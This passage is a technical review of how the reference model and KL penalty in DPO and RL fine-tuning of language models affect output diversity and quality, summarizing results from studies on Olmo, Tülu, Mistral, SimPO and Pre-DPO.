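| pass@k | Find the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct | It rises with accuracy, even if the correct answers become less varied |

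Nicolicioiu and colleagues distinguish functional diversity (how quickly pass@k rises as k grows) from semantic diversity (how many different strategies the samples use). They report that token entropy captures neither.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, use a measure that separates variety from accuracy. They take the correct replies to a problem and calculate the chance that two of them use different solutions:

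PCMD = 1 − Σ q_c²

Here q_c is the share of correct replies that use solution c. Pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD) is 0 when every correct reply uses the same solution and 0.5 when correct replies split evenly between two solutions.

In the running example, whether tilting the anchor at β = 0.5 reduces diversity depends on the measure. Entropy falls because the bad reply, D, nearly disappears. But the expected number of different good replies in eight samples rises from 2.24 to 2.28, and PCMD stays at 0.475. PCMD best matches the question of inheritance, but it requires a checker that can tell one solution from another.

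### Base, SFT and preference-tuned models compared

Early studies disagreed about which training step reduces diversity. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, they found that RLHF reduced diversity in summarization, both among replies to one prompt and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference in instruction following. O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) measured the change in diversity at each step of a typical pipeline in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, cite that work as tracing the loss in creative tasks to the reward step, and cite other studies that attribute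 narrow storytelling to DPO and narrow reasoning to supervised fine-tuning.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the training data explains much of this disagreement. They sampled 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks from 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers published a checkpoint after every stage. Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, DPO and RL in the same order but with different data. The table gives the average embedding distance as a percentage of the base model's.

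| Olmo 3 version | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |

Only two teacher models wrote the roughly 2.3 million reasoning traces in Think's SFT data. The Instruct data came from more sources. Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think SFT model and, in the median task, recovered 40% of the diversity that Think had lost. Training on more varied examples can therefore broaden a narrow SFT model.

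DPO removed about a tenth of Think's remaining diversity but over a third of Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had little diversity left to lose. But the two models' preference pairs also differed, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a narrower anchor from that of different data.

The RL stage had no KL penalty, so no anchor constrained it. A third version, RL-Zero, skipped SFT and DPO and applied RL directly to the base model. It kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, so RL alone did not cause a large loss here. But RL-Zero's stories were also no better than the base model's, winning about half of their comparisons with them, while stories from the final Think and Instruct models won over 97%.

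Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct replies, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following formatting instructions, but only 38% on a set of programming problems. Both percentages describe sharpened versions of the models that would serve as anchors, because the team sampled at a temperature of 0.6, whereas a KL penalty normally uses the anchor's unmodified probabilities.

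Lexical measures would have been misleading, because the tuned model, Think, told more similar stories in more varied wording. On a story-writing task, embedding distance fell from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20 for Think, while a length-adjusted count of distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

Results for OLMo-2, an earlier family, differ by model size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, on a story-writing task. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO caused the larger reduction, 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. In a separate public RLHF pipeline, SFT caused the largest drop, from 4.05 to 2.35. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measures how predictable each new reply becomes to a language model that has read the earlier ones.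 By this measure, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model lost diversity at every stage, including the final RLVR stage, on two sets of prompts.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, put more emphasis on SFT. They sampled 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended questions and found that replies were already very similar after SFT, while DPO and RLVR made them only modestly more similar. DPO's effect looks larger than that in their figures. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, average cosine similarity rose from 0.706 after SFT to 0.802 after DPO, so the average distance between replies fell by about a third. The distance fell by about as much in the 70-billion-parameter version, and by 13% to 15% in two Olmo 3 models. This comparison also left out the base models, so it doesn't show how much diversity SFT itself removed.

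### The case for blaming DPO

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) concludes that SFT preserves diversity and DPO destroys it. The evidence comes mainly from Zephyr, a model trained from Mistral 7B with SFT and then DPO at β = 0.1. Liu sampled ten short answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and grouped answers that shared enough two-character sequences. The single-cluster rate is the share of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group.

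| Zephyr checkpoint | Single-cluster rate | Average groups per ten answers | Token entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0% | 9.28 | 1.175 |
| SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 | 1.055 |
| SFT and DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 | 0.776 |

The single-cluster rates correspond to zero, three and eight questions. They support the claim that complete collapse happened mostly at the DPO stage, though with very few cases. The average number of clusters fell by nearly the same amount at each stage. Token entropy also fell at both stages, with about 70% of the total drop at DPO.

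Tülu 3, a second lineage, provides little support for a general rule. Its single-cluster rate was zero for the base and SFT models and 0.5%, or one question, for the final model. The average number of groups fell from 9.46 to 9.02 after SFT, then rose to 9.31 after DPO and RLVR, reversing about two-thirds of that small loss.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites much larger figures from the same paper by Liu, reporting that 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions produce a single cluster after alignment. The two numbers come from grouping an aligned model's answers to 790 questions in two ways, by character overlap (40%) and by embeddings (79%), so they are not a range across models or a change between stages.

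Both rates depend on the details of the test. Answers were limited to 40 tokens, and when Liu raised the limit to 200 in a 50-question test, the rate based on character overlap fell from 32% to 8%. The paper also reports its thresholds inconsistently. The rate rises from 28% to 55% as the required overlap goes from 0.3 to 0.5, although by the paper's definition a stricter requirement should merge fewer answers.

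In Liu's strongest contrast, the single-cluster rate is 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the aligned version. Qwen's developers have not released a checkpoint from after SFT alone, so nobody can tell how much of this diversity loss happened during SFT and how much happened later.

### Does SFT create the narrowing or expose it?

Base models and SFT models are difficult to compare because they need different prompts. A base model continues text and often doesn't answer a direct question. Fortier and colleagues asked base models to complete metaphors and found that the prompt's style had a large effect. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many things. When the prompt began with a cheerful phrase typical of an assistant, 87% of the model's metaphors described time as a river.

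*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) addresses part of this problem by giving the base model three example answers, with their formatting in one version and without it in another. However, examples can also steer the replies. Fortier and colleagues found that nature-themed examples led base models to produce more metaphors about nature. A developer who uses the base model as the anchor should therefore measure its diversity on the exact prompts that training will use, since varied replies to one prompt format don't guarantee varied replies to another.

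Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors that avoided their five test topics. The resulting model still favored certain images, with the most common one appearing in 39% of samples, averaged over the topics. Adding one training example per topic that used this image raised the figure to 69%. Adding one food metaphor per topic, such as time as a sandwich, lowered it to 32%, and the model never adopted the food images.

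They conclude that SFT can amplify a pattern but not introduce one. Their follow-up test weakens the claim that SFT can't introduce a pattern, because five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to teach it. Ordinary SFT datasets can contain thousands of examples with the same structure or style. For some topics, the most common image also changed between the base, SFT and fully tuned models, so later training can affect which of several latent patterns dominates.

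*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares models with human data instead of their base models. Its collision ratio is the chance that two samples from the model match, divided by the chance that two human replies match. A ratio above 1 means the model is too narrow, and a ratio below 1 means it is too diverse. Before fine-tuning, three of four small instruction-tuned models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on social surveys. After fine-tuning on enough survey responses, all four medians were close to 1. On programming problems, where the comparison allowed for partial similarity between programs, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them towards 1.

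Limited data can make a model less diverse or more diverse than the human data it learns from. Suppose people choose each of two answers half the time, so two people agree with probability 0.50. If half of all training runs give a 60–40 split and the other half give 40–60, the models average to the correct 50–50 split, but two samples from any one model agree with probability 0.52. Random errors therefore make models slightly too narrow on average. A model that starts out more spread out than the human data can still be too diverse if it has not yet learned which answers are common.

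The paper also proves that the gap between the two matching probabilities is at most the square root of KL(target‖model), a forward KL. If this KL is 0.01 nats, the probabilities differ by at most 0.1. The bound is uninformative once the KL reaches 1 nat, so it is most useful for short answers. It also compares the model only with the distribution that produced the training data. An SFT model that perfectly matches the output of two similar teachers would be well calibrated by this standard but would still be a narrow anchor.

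### Models that describe distributions they cannot sample

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, prompted models to match a stated distribution, such as answering A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. They compared 200 separate replies with the stated percentages and measured the error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In this example, a model that always answers A has an error of 0.30.

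For OLMo-2, the average distance over five targets was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. SFT and DPO added nearly equal amounts. Base models from three other families had average distances of about 0.20, while their instruction-tuned versions ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. The instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, which Jang and colleagues describe as trained with supervised tuning only, had an average distance of 0.45. This supports the view that a large loss of diversity does not require preference training.

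They then varied the strength of the tuning by adding different multiples of the SFT model's weight change to the OLMo-2 base model. The distance rose from 0.236 with none of the change to 0.317 with all of it and 0.410 with 1.25 times the change. The prompt stayed the same, so it cannot explain the trend. More training does not always increase the distance. A Qwen2.5 model with extensive further pretraining on code had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than the original base model's 0.203.

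The tuned models still had information about the target distributions. When OpenAI's GPT-4o produced one answer per call, its average distance from the target was 0.52, but it was 0.03 when Jang and colleagues asked the model to write out the distribution in a single reply. On 100 survey questions, asking for a description of public opinion gave a distance of 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 for combining answers from simulated respondents.

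This matters for the choice of anchor because the anchor affects the KL penalty only through the probability it gives each reply. An anchor that can describe many opinions but always gives the same one when asked pulls the policy towards that answer.

### Varying the penalty while keeping the anchor

d'Aliberti and colleagues tested how well an anchor preserves diversity in RLVR. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on problems with many correct solutions, using a version of GRPO and six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3. The anchor was the model from which training started. For comparison, they developed a replay method that stores one example of each correct solution the model finds and trains on all stored solutions equally.

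Results at β = 0.3 differed greatly between tasks. PantryPlan is a planning task with ingredient constraints, and MathIR is an algebra task in which different sequences of steps count as different solutions.

| Task and method | PCMD | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan, KL penalty | 0.931 | 0.825 |
| PantryPlan, replay | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| MathIR, KL penalty | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| MathIR, replay | 0.039 | 0.816 |

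The starting policy already had a PCMD of 0.91 on PantryPlan, so the penalty preserved a broad distribution with little loss of accuracy compared with replay. Without the penalty, PCMD on PantryPlan ended at zero. On MathIR, the penalty kept slightly more variety among correct answers, but the model solved far fewer problems.

The formula for the tilted distribution suggests why a strong penalty can hurt performance so much. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, β = 0.3 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/0.3), or about 28. If the anchor solved a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the optimal policy would solve it in about 2.7% of attempts, giving a pass@8 of only 0.20. The 1-in-1,000 rate is illustrative, not an estimate of the starting model's accuracy on MathIR, but the example shows how poor coverage can limit a policy even when its anchor is diverse.

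Averaged over the three tasks with a measurable starting diversity, larger β preserved more diversity but reduced pass@8. At the exact optimum, β would not affect PCMD, because all correct answers earn the same reward. The trend therefore suggests that runs with a weak penalty did not reach the optimum, which fits the feedback loop that favors answers already common in the policy's samples. Part of the trend could also come from the measurement, since PCMD is defined only for problems with at least two correct replies, and this set changes with β.

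### An experiment that would isolate the anchor

None of these comparisons changes only the anchor. From one checkpoint to the next, the weights and usually the training data change as well, and in the RLVR sweep β changes while the anchor stays the same. A direct test would train several policies from the same starting weights, with the same data, reward, β and number of steps, but with anchors of different entropy.

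The anchors would need to be similar apart from their entropy. If the high-entropy anchor also gave more bad replies or covered more good ones, that could explain a difference in the final policy. Jang and colleagues' method of scaling a weight change, or flattening or sharpening a single model's output distribution, could supply a graded series of anchors from one model family. Researchers would still have to check that the anchors gave good replies about equally often.

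The most informative result would be the ratio of a policy's probabilities for two equally good replies, A and C, measured at several values of β and after different amounts of training. Suppose two policies start from identical weights, but one anchor makes A 12 times as likely as C and the other makes it 3 times as likely. If the policies fully inherit these proportions, they should end at 12 to 1 and 3 to 1. If both end at the same ratio, the anchor has no effect on it, and the cause must be something the runs share, such as their starting weights or the learning process. If the ratios differ by less than the anchors' ratios do, the size of the difference would show how much of the anchor's preference carries over.

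A few existing experiments meet some of these conditions. GX-Chen and colleagues separated the anchor from the starting policy, but only in a small simulation. Liu, Liu and Cohan changed only the anchor of a real language model, but they chose the new anchor for its capability, not its entropy. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity before and after DPO for two SFT models that differed greatly in breadth, but each model served as both the anchor and the starting policy, and each had its own preference data. D'Aliberti and colleagues kept the rest of the training setup fixed in their sweep, but it included anchor distributions that were broad on some tasks and narrow on others, so differences between the tasks could also explain the results.

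## Which model should serve as the anchor, and is one needed?

The SFT model is a workable anchor for DPO, but anchoring to a better-trained model from the same family often produces a stronger policy. Training on fixed preference pairs can also succeed without an anchor if something else limits drift. In RL, the need for an anchor seems to depend on whether the reward comes from a learned model or a checker.

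### How tightly to hold the SFT model

Little direct evidence compares the base model with the SFT model as an anchor, apart from a brief remark by Ouyang and colleagues that both gave similar results. The base model is attractive mainly because its outputs are diverse. Its main weakness is that it gives good replies little probability, because it often continues a question instead of answering it. If good replies have a total probability of 1% under the anchor and a reward 1 higher than the bad ones, β must fall to about 0.22 before the tilted distribution gives them half the probability. An anchor that already answers properly needs far less tilting.

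Most research on the choice of anchor uses the SFT model as the baseline and scores the results on AlpacaEval 2, a set of about 800 instructions. GPT-4 compares each reply with one written by GPT-4 Turbo, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4's preference for long replies. At a win rate of 16%, sampling error alone is roughly one percentage point.

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu and colleagues used this test to study how the anchor affects DPO. The paper was released in 2024 and published in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in 2025. The result is early, and the models are now old. One was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on UltraChat, a dialogue dataset, and the other was Tulu 2, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model of the same size. The preference data came from UltraFeedback, which has about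 64,000 prompts with four replies each. For each prompt, the reply that GPT-4 scored highest was the chosen one, and the rejected one was picked at random from the other three.

They first anchored each model on itself and varied β. The table gives length-controlled win rates in percent.

| β | Mistral | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
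| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate output |

These results suggest that β = 0.1, which earlier developers had used to train both model families, was too cautious. But the best β was close to values that hurt performance. Halving Mistral's best β lowered its score by almost four points. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model also did best at 0.02, and it degenerated at 0.001.

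The Mistral policy had its best result on held-out pairs at β = 0.005, where it gave the better reply a higher probability in 70.4% of them. The drop at small β therefore did not come from a failure to learn the preferences. However, the probabilities of a few tokens had changed drastically. Among common tokens, the one that ends a reply lost the most probability on average, and it lost more as β fell, so replies became longer. DPO's penalty applies to the probability of a whole reply and does not prevent extreme changes in individual tokens' probabilities.

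### When a stronger anchor helped

Liu and colleagues then kept the starting weights and used a more capable model as the anchor. They tried Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which scored 20.55 on its own, and Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scored 34.40. The table shows each policy's best score over several values of β.

| Anchor | Mistral policy | Tulu 2 policy |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own SFT model | 16.25 (β = 0.01) | 10.46 (β = 0.02) |
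| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.25 (β = 1) | 7.85 (β = 1) |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 15.37 (β = 0.01) | 11.17 (β = 1) |

A stronger anchor helped in two of the four cases, but only the four-point gain for Mistral is clearly larger than sampling error. Llama 3 was by far the strongest model, yet the Mistral policy did slightly worse when anchored to Llama 3 than when anchored to its own SFT model. With the Mistral anchor, Tulu 2 never beat its starting score, and it degenerated at β = 0.1 and below.

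Liu and colleagues suggest that the anchor must be compatible with the policy. The two Mistral models came from the same base model, and Tulu 2 came from an earlier Llama. But Llama 3 uses a different tokenizer from Tulu 2 and is ten times its size, and the gain was only 0.7 points. Liu and colleagues also had no way to measure compatibility, because the KL divergence between two models is hard to estimate over so many possible replies.

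The helpful anchors worked best at a much larger β, which may be because the tilted distribution approaches the anchor as β grows. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point if that is the anchor, but trains the policy to imitate the anchor if the anchor is a better model. The Mistral policy still scored 18.74 at β = 10, and its best score was just below the anchor's 20.55. The gain may therefore come more from imitation than from better use of the preference data.

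### Training once to find the anchor for a second run

A developer can avoid the compatibility problem by making the anchor from the policy itself. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues anchored the Mistral SFT model to a copy of it that they had trained with DPO, and tried five values of β. The best new policy scored 16.75 and the anchor scored 16.24, a difference within sampling error. The other four policies scored lower than the anchor.

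Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, developed a similar idea into a general procedure. They first train the SFT model on the preference pairs, using either DPO or SimPO, which needs no anchor. Then, unlike sDPO and other methods that update the anchor during training, they return to the original SFT weights and run DPO on the same pairs, with the trained model as a fixed anchor.

The anchor affects this second run by changing how much each pair counts. Let Δθ be the log-probability of the chosen reply minus that of the rejected reply under the policy, and let Δref be the same difference under the anchor. DPO multiplies each pair's update by the weight

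λ = σ(β(Δref − Δθ))

When the policy starts as a copy of the anchor, every pair has a weight of 0.5. If the anchor was instead trained in a first run, the weights vary between pairs from the start of the second run. For example, when β = 0.1 and Δθ = 0, a pair with Δref = 10 has a weight of 0.73, while one with Δref = −10 has a weight of 0.27. The second run therefore gives more weight to pairs that were learned successfully in the first. Pan and colleagues argue that the remaining pairs are often too difficult or conflict with the rest of the data.

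Pre-DPO raised the AlpacaEval score in all eight comparisons, by 2.5 points on average, across four Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters and both kinds of first run. Longer training did not explain the gain. For the Llama 3.2 3B instruction-tuned model, one epoch of ordinary DPO scored 36.3, two epochs scored 35.2, and Pre-DPO scored 39.3 with as much total training as the two-epoch run.

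In another experiment, Pan and colleagues split UltraFeedback randomly into halves and ran ordinary DPO on each. The resulting models scored 11.6 and 13.9, a gap almost as large as the average benefit of Pre-DPO. A guiding anchor trained on the same half raised the first score to 13.9 but the second only to 14.1. Because scores can vary this much, the consistent improvement across eight comparisons is better evidence for Pre-DPO than the size of any one gain.

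In theory, the second run has no target that a single run could not have. If both runs reached their exact optimum for the same rewards, the result would be proportional to

π_SFT · exp(r/β₁) · exp(r/β₂)

This is the optimum of one run with 1/β = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, the best β was 0.01 for the first run and 0.05 for the second. Together they have the same optimum as a single run at about 0.0083. Pan and colleagues had already tried ordinary DPO at 0.005 and 0.01 and found 0.01 better. If Pre-DPO's advantage is real, it probably comes from the path training takes rather than from a better optimum.

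### Pairs that the anchor ranks the wrong way round

The same weighting can weaken training on pairs where the anchor gives the rejected reply a higher probability than the chosen one. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call these pessimistic pairs. They are common even with a well-trained anchor. Yuan and colleagues found that about 45% of UltraFeedback's training pairs were pessimistic when the anchor was a Llama 3 8B model they had already trained with SimPO.

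In their example, β is 1 and Δref is −3, so the anchor makes the rejected reply about 20 times as likely as the chosen one. During training, Δθ rises to −1. The policy still makes the rejected reply 2.7 times as likely, but it has improved so much relative to the anchor that DPO's weight has fallen to σ(−2), or 0.12. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. Their fix replaces Δθ − Δref in the loss with

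Δθ − max(0, Δref)

For a pessimistic pair, the loss then depends only on the policy's own ranking. For all other pairs it is unchanged.

| Δθ | Odds of the rejected reply against the chosen one | DPO weight | Weight with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (the anchor's value) | 20 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 to 2.7 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

Whether the DPO weight fades too early depends on the goal. If the chosen reply's reward is higher by 1, the tilted distribution at β = 1 has a Δθ of −3 + 1 = −2, so a policy at −1 has already moved past that optimum. The fading weight is therefore consistent with the KL penalty, and the fix changes the target. Changing the target is reasonable if the developer trusts the label more than the anchor, but Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the fix could amplify errors when the label is wrong and the anchor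 is right.

The fix also reduces inherited concentration. In the running example, suppose raters are evenly split between A and C. DPO keeps the anchor's 12-to-1 ratio. The modified loss uses log 12 as the anchor's margin when raters choose A, but 0 when they choose C. The loss is lowest when the policy's margin is halfway between these values, at ½ log 12, so the ratio falls to √12, about 3.5 to 1, for every β. AlpacaEval would not reveal this change because it evaluates one reply per instruction.

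Yuan and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B SFT model with and without the fix, keeping the anchor and all other settings the same. With the fix, the AlpacaEval score rose from 24.3 to 28.8, and the share of held-out pairs that the policy ranked correctly rose from 55.9% to 60.4%. Adding a supervised loss on chosen replies to ordinary DPO gave an AlpacaEval score of only 26.1.

Their main result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, also reflects two other changes. They used a SimPO-trained model from the same family as the anchor and subtracted a fixed margin of 10 from the difference in the loss. With the Llama 3 8B SFT model, the full method scored 34.7. Using the ordinary anchor instead lowered the score to 29.3, and removing only the margin lowered it to 33.2. Changing the anchor therefore contributed about as much as the fix.

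### What replaces the anchor on fixed preference pairs?

If the anchor gives every reply the same probability, Δref is zero for every pair. The DPO loss becomes

−log σ(β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x))

Liu and colleagues prove that the loss without an anchor corresponds to maximizing reward plus β times the policy's entropy, so dropping the anchor is in this sense the same as using a uniform one. At β = 1, this is the preference-matching objective of Xiao and colleagues. In the running example at β = 0.5, A, B and C each get 31.9% and D gets 4.3%, compared with 1.5% for D under the original anchor.

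A model trained on fixed preference pairs with a uniform anchor does not usually produce gibberish, even though the anchor does nothing to discourage it. The pairs contain only fluent replies, and the loss compares only those. The starting weights largely determine the probabilities of all other replies, so they act as an informal anchor, at least while training is short and the learning rate is low.

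Liu and colleagues tested this plain loss on the Mistral model. The loss scored 12.84 at its best β, compared with 16.25 for DPO, and produced replies about twice as long. They also tried an anchor that ignores the prompt and uses the SFT model's probability for the reply alone, and this scored 13.63. These results favor keeping an ordinary anchor, but they tested without most of the safeguards that practical methods add.

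*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) divides each reply's log-probability by the reply's length and requires the chosen reply to outscore the rejected one by a fixed margin γ. It addresses a mismatch in DPO, which compares the policy with the anchor during training, although the finished model generates text without the anchor. After DPO training, the policy gave the chosen reply a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one in only about half of the paper's training pairs.

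Other methods rely on continued supervised training. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) combines the plain loss with an SFT loss on the chosen reply. *ORPO* (2024) merges preference training with the SFT stage and compares the odds of the two replies, p/(1 − p), instead of their probabilities. It argues that a probability ratio would suppress the rejected reply too strongly in a model that has not yet adapted to the task. As *RainbowPO* (2024) notes, ORPO also normalizes for length by computing p from the average log-probability per token.

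*DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) describes both length normalization and the 1 − p term as substitutes for the anchor. Its method, Diverse Preference Learning (DPL), adds a penalty on the rejected reply's probability. "Diverse" refers to differences in preference strength, not to variety in the model's output. For example, if both replies scored well and neither was clearly better, DPL trains on the chosen reply and turns off the comparison with the rejected one.

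| Method | Quantity compared between replies | What else limits drift |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Log-probability relative to the anchor | Nothing further in the loss |
| CPO | Log-probability | SFT loss on the chosen reply |
| SimPO | Average log-probability per token | Fixed margin and low learning rate |
| ORPO | Log-odds, normalized for length | SFT loss on the chosen reply |
| DPL | Simplified form of the SimPO or ORPO quantity | SFT loss and a penalty on the rejected reply |

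The equivalence with a uniform anchor is exact only for the plain loss, without SimPO's length normalization and margin. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives SimPO from the same entropy objective but describes these two terms as practical additions. The fixed margin cannot come from any real anchor if the data contain chains of preferences. If A is preferred to B and B to C, and the anchor's log-ratio is 1 for each pair, then its log-ratio for A over C must be 2, but SimPO uses the same margin for all three pairs.

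Meng and colleagues tuned each method separately and compared AlpacaEval scores in four settings.

| Starting model | DPO | CPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT on UltraChat | 15.1 | 9.8 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8 | 23.8 | 24.5 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT on UltraChat | 18.2 | 10.8 | 12.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3 | 28.9 | 28.5 | 44.7 |

SimPO, CPO and ORPO all remove the anchor, but only SimPO beat DPO throughout, so removing the anchor is not an advantage in itself. For the first Mistral model, SimPO's score fell to 16.8 without the margin and to 11.9, below DPO's score, without length normalization. Yuan and colleagues later found SimPO ahead of DPO in four similar settings, even though the β values they tried for DPO included 0.01. Pan and colleagues found that SimPO was clearly better on UltraFeedback's original replies, but DPO was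 slightly better when the instruction-tuned model being trained wrote the compared replies.

Nath and colleagues report an AlpacaEval win rate of 16.2% for the better version of DPL, compared with 11.2% for ORPO and 10.9% for SimPO, all trained from Phi-3-Mini. This comparison favors DPL because it used GPT-4's graded scores, which ORPO and SimPO did not use, and because ORPO and SimPO ran with default settings.

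SimPO's policy stayed fairly close to its starting point without any penalty for moving away from it. Meng and colleagues attribute this to a low learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of pretrained models. But they warn that the loss doesn't prevent a policy's text from deteriorating even when the loss is low. SimPO also took about 20% less time to run than DPO.

### Removing the anchor from RL with a reward model

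This danger is greater in RL, because the policy generates its own training data and can drift towards text the reward model was not trained on. Çağatan and Akgün tested an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on a summarization task. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the KL-penalized runs stayed stable. All the runs with an entropy bonus quickly over-optimized, meaning they exploited the reward model while their summaries got worse.

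Lowering the learning rate tenfold stabilized the smallest and largest models. But the smallest did about as well with the bonus set to zero, so its stability did not come from the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed even at half the reduced rate.

Of the two terms, only the KL term pulls the policy back towards ordinary text. Suppose a meaningless reply has a log-probability of −200 under the anchor and −50 under a policy that has drifted. At β = 0.05, the KL term subtracts 0.05 × 150 = 7.5 from the reply's reward, while an entropy bonus adds 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 because the reply is still rare. Çağatan and Akgün divide the bonus by the reply's length, which makes it smaller but still positive.

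Reversing the sign of the bonus to reward low entropy stopped over-optimization in the smallest model but did not help the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Each configuration had only one run, so this difference between sizes could be due to chance. The contrast with the KL-penalized runs at the higher learning rate is more convincing because it appeared at all three sizes.

### Dropping the KL term when a checker gives the reward

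The case for an anchor is weaker in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a good checker is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. Omitting the KL penalty also removes the need to run a second model. Many reasoning recipes omit it, but they lose its protection for the variety of correct answers.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, study this loss in a simplified setting. They represent planning as finding a path through a network of nodes, give a reward of 1 for any valid path, and assume the model's next step depends only on its current node and its target. Without a KL penalty, RL is then equivalent to supervised training on the valid paths the model finds itself. The probability of invalid paths falls to zero, but diversity keeps declining even after every path the model produces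 is valid.

This decline suggests an effect beyond the feedback account of Sinha and colleagues, in which the exact gradient vanishes once all available answers earn the same reward. Training estimates the gradient from samples, and the estimates fluctuate around zero. Wang and colleagues measure narrowness by the KL divergence from a uniform choice among the valid steps. This divergence is a convex function of the logits, so random changes that average to zero still increase it on average. Chance alone can therefore lead a policy to settle on one of several equally good answers, even one that was not the most likely at the start.

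With a KL penalty of weight β, each step that keeps any probability has a final probability proportional to

π_base · exp(p/β)

Here π_base is the step's probability under the base model, which in this paper means the model after SFT, and p is the probability that the step belongs to a valid path. The penalty therefore preserves rare valid steps but limits how much their probability can rise. Suppose one of two possible steps always leads to a valid path and the other never does. At β = 0.5, the valid step's probability rises from 50% to 88%, but from 1% to only 7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps when the base model is already reasonably capable and can hinder learning when it is not. How capable the base model must be depends on β, since at β = 0.1 the valid step's probability would rise from 1% to 99.6%.

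Their experiments with a one-layer transformer and a 100-node network fit this account. Without the penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training problems but eventually gave only one path for each, and its accuracy on new problems began to fall. With the penalty, it kept many paths but made more mistakes in training.

D'Aliberti and colleagues found both sides of this trade-off in a larger model, using PantryPlan and MathIR. But Olmo 3's RL-Zero version stayed diverse without a KL penalty, so collapse may take longer than a real training run. Before deciding, a developer can sample answers from the candidate anchor on the training problems and measure how often they are correct and how varied the correct ones are.

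## What happens if the anchor is flattened or sharpened?

Flattening the anchor makes the policy spread its probability more evenly over good replies, but also makes bad replies more likely. Sharpening has the opposite effects. Most experiments change the sharpness of the whole target policy instead of the anchor's alone, so there is little direct evidence about flattened anchors.

### Separate weights for entropy and cross-entropy

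The KL penalty combines the policy's entropy, H(π), with the cross-entropy, H(π, π_ref) = −Σ π(y) log π_ref(y), which measures how unlikely the policy's replies are under the anchor, on average. The reverse KL is the difference between them:

KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

The ordinary penalty therefore rewards variety and charges for unlikely replies at the same rate, β. Suppose a developer gives them separate weights, η for entropy and β for cross-entropy:

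J(π) = E[r] + η · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

= −η Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / (π_ref(y)^(β/η) · exp(r(y)/η))]

The same argument as for the ordinary objective then gives the optimum:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^κ · exp(r(y)/η), where κ = β/η

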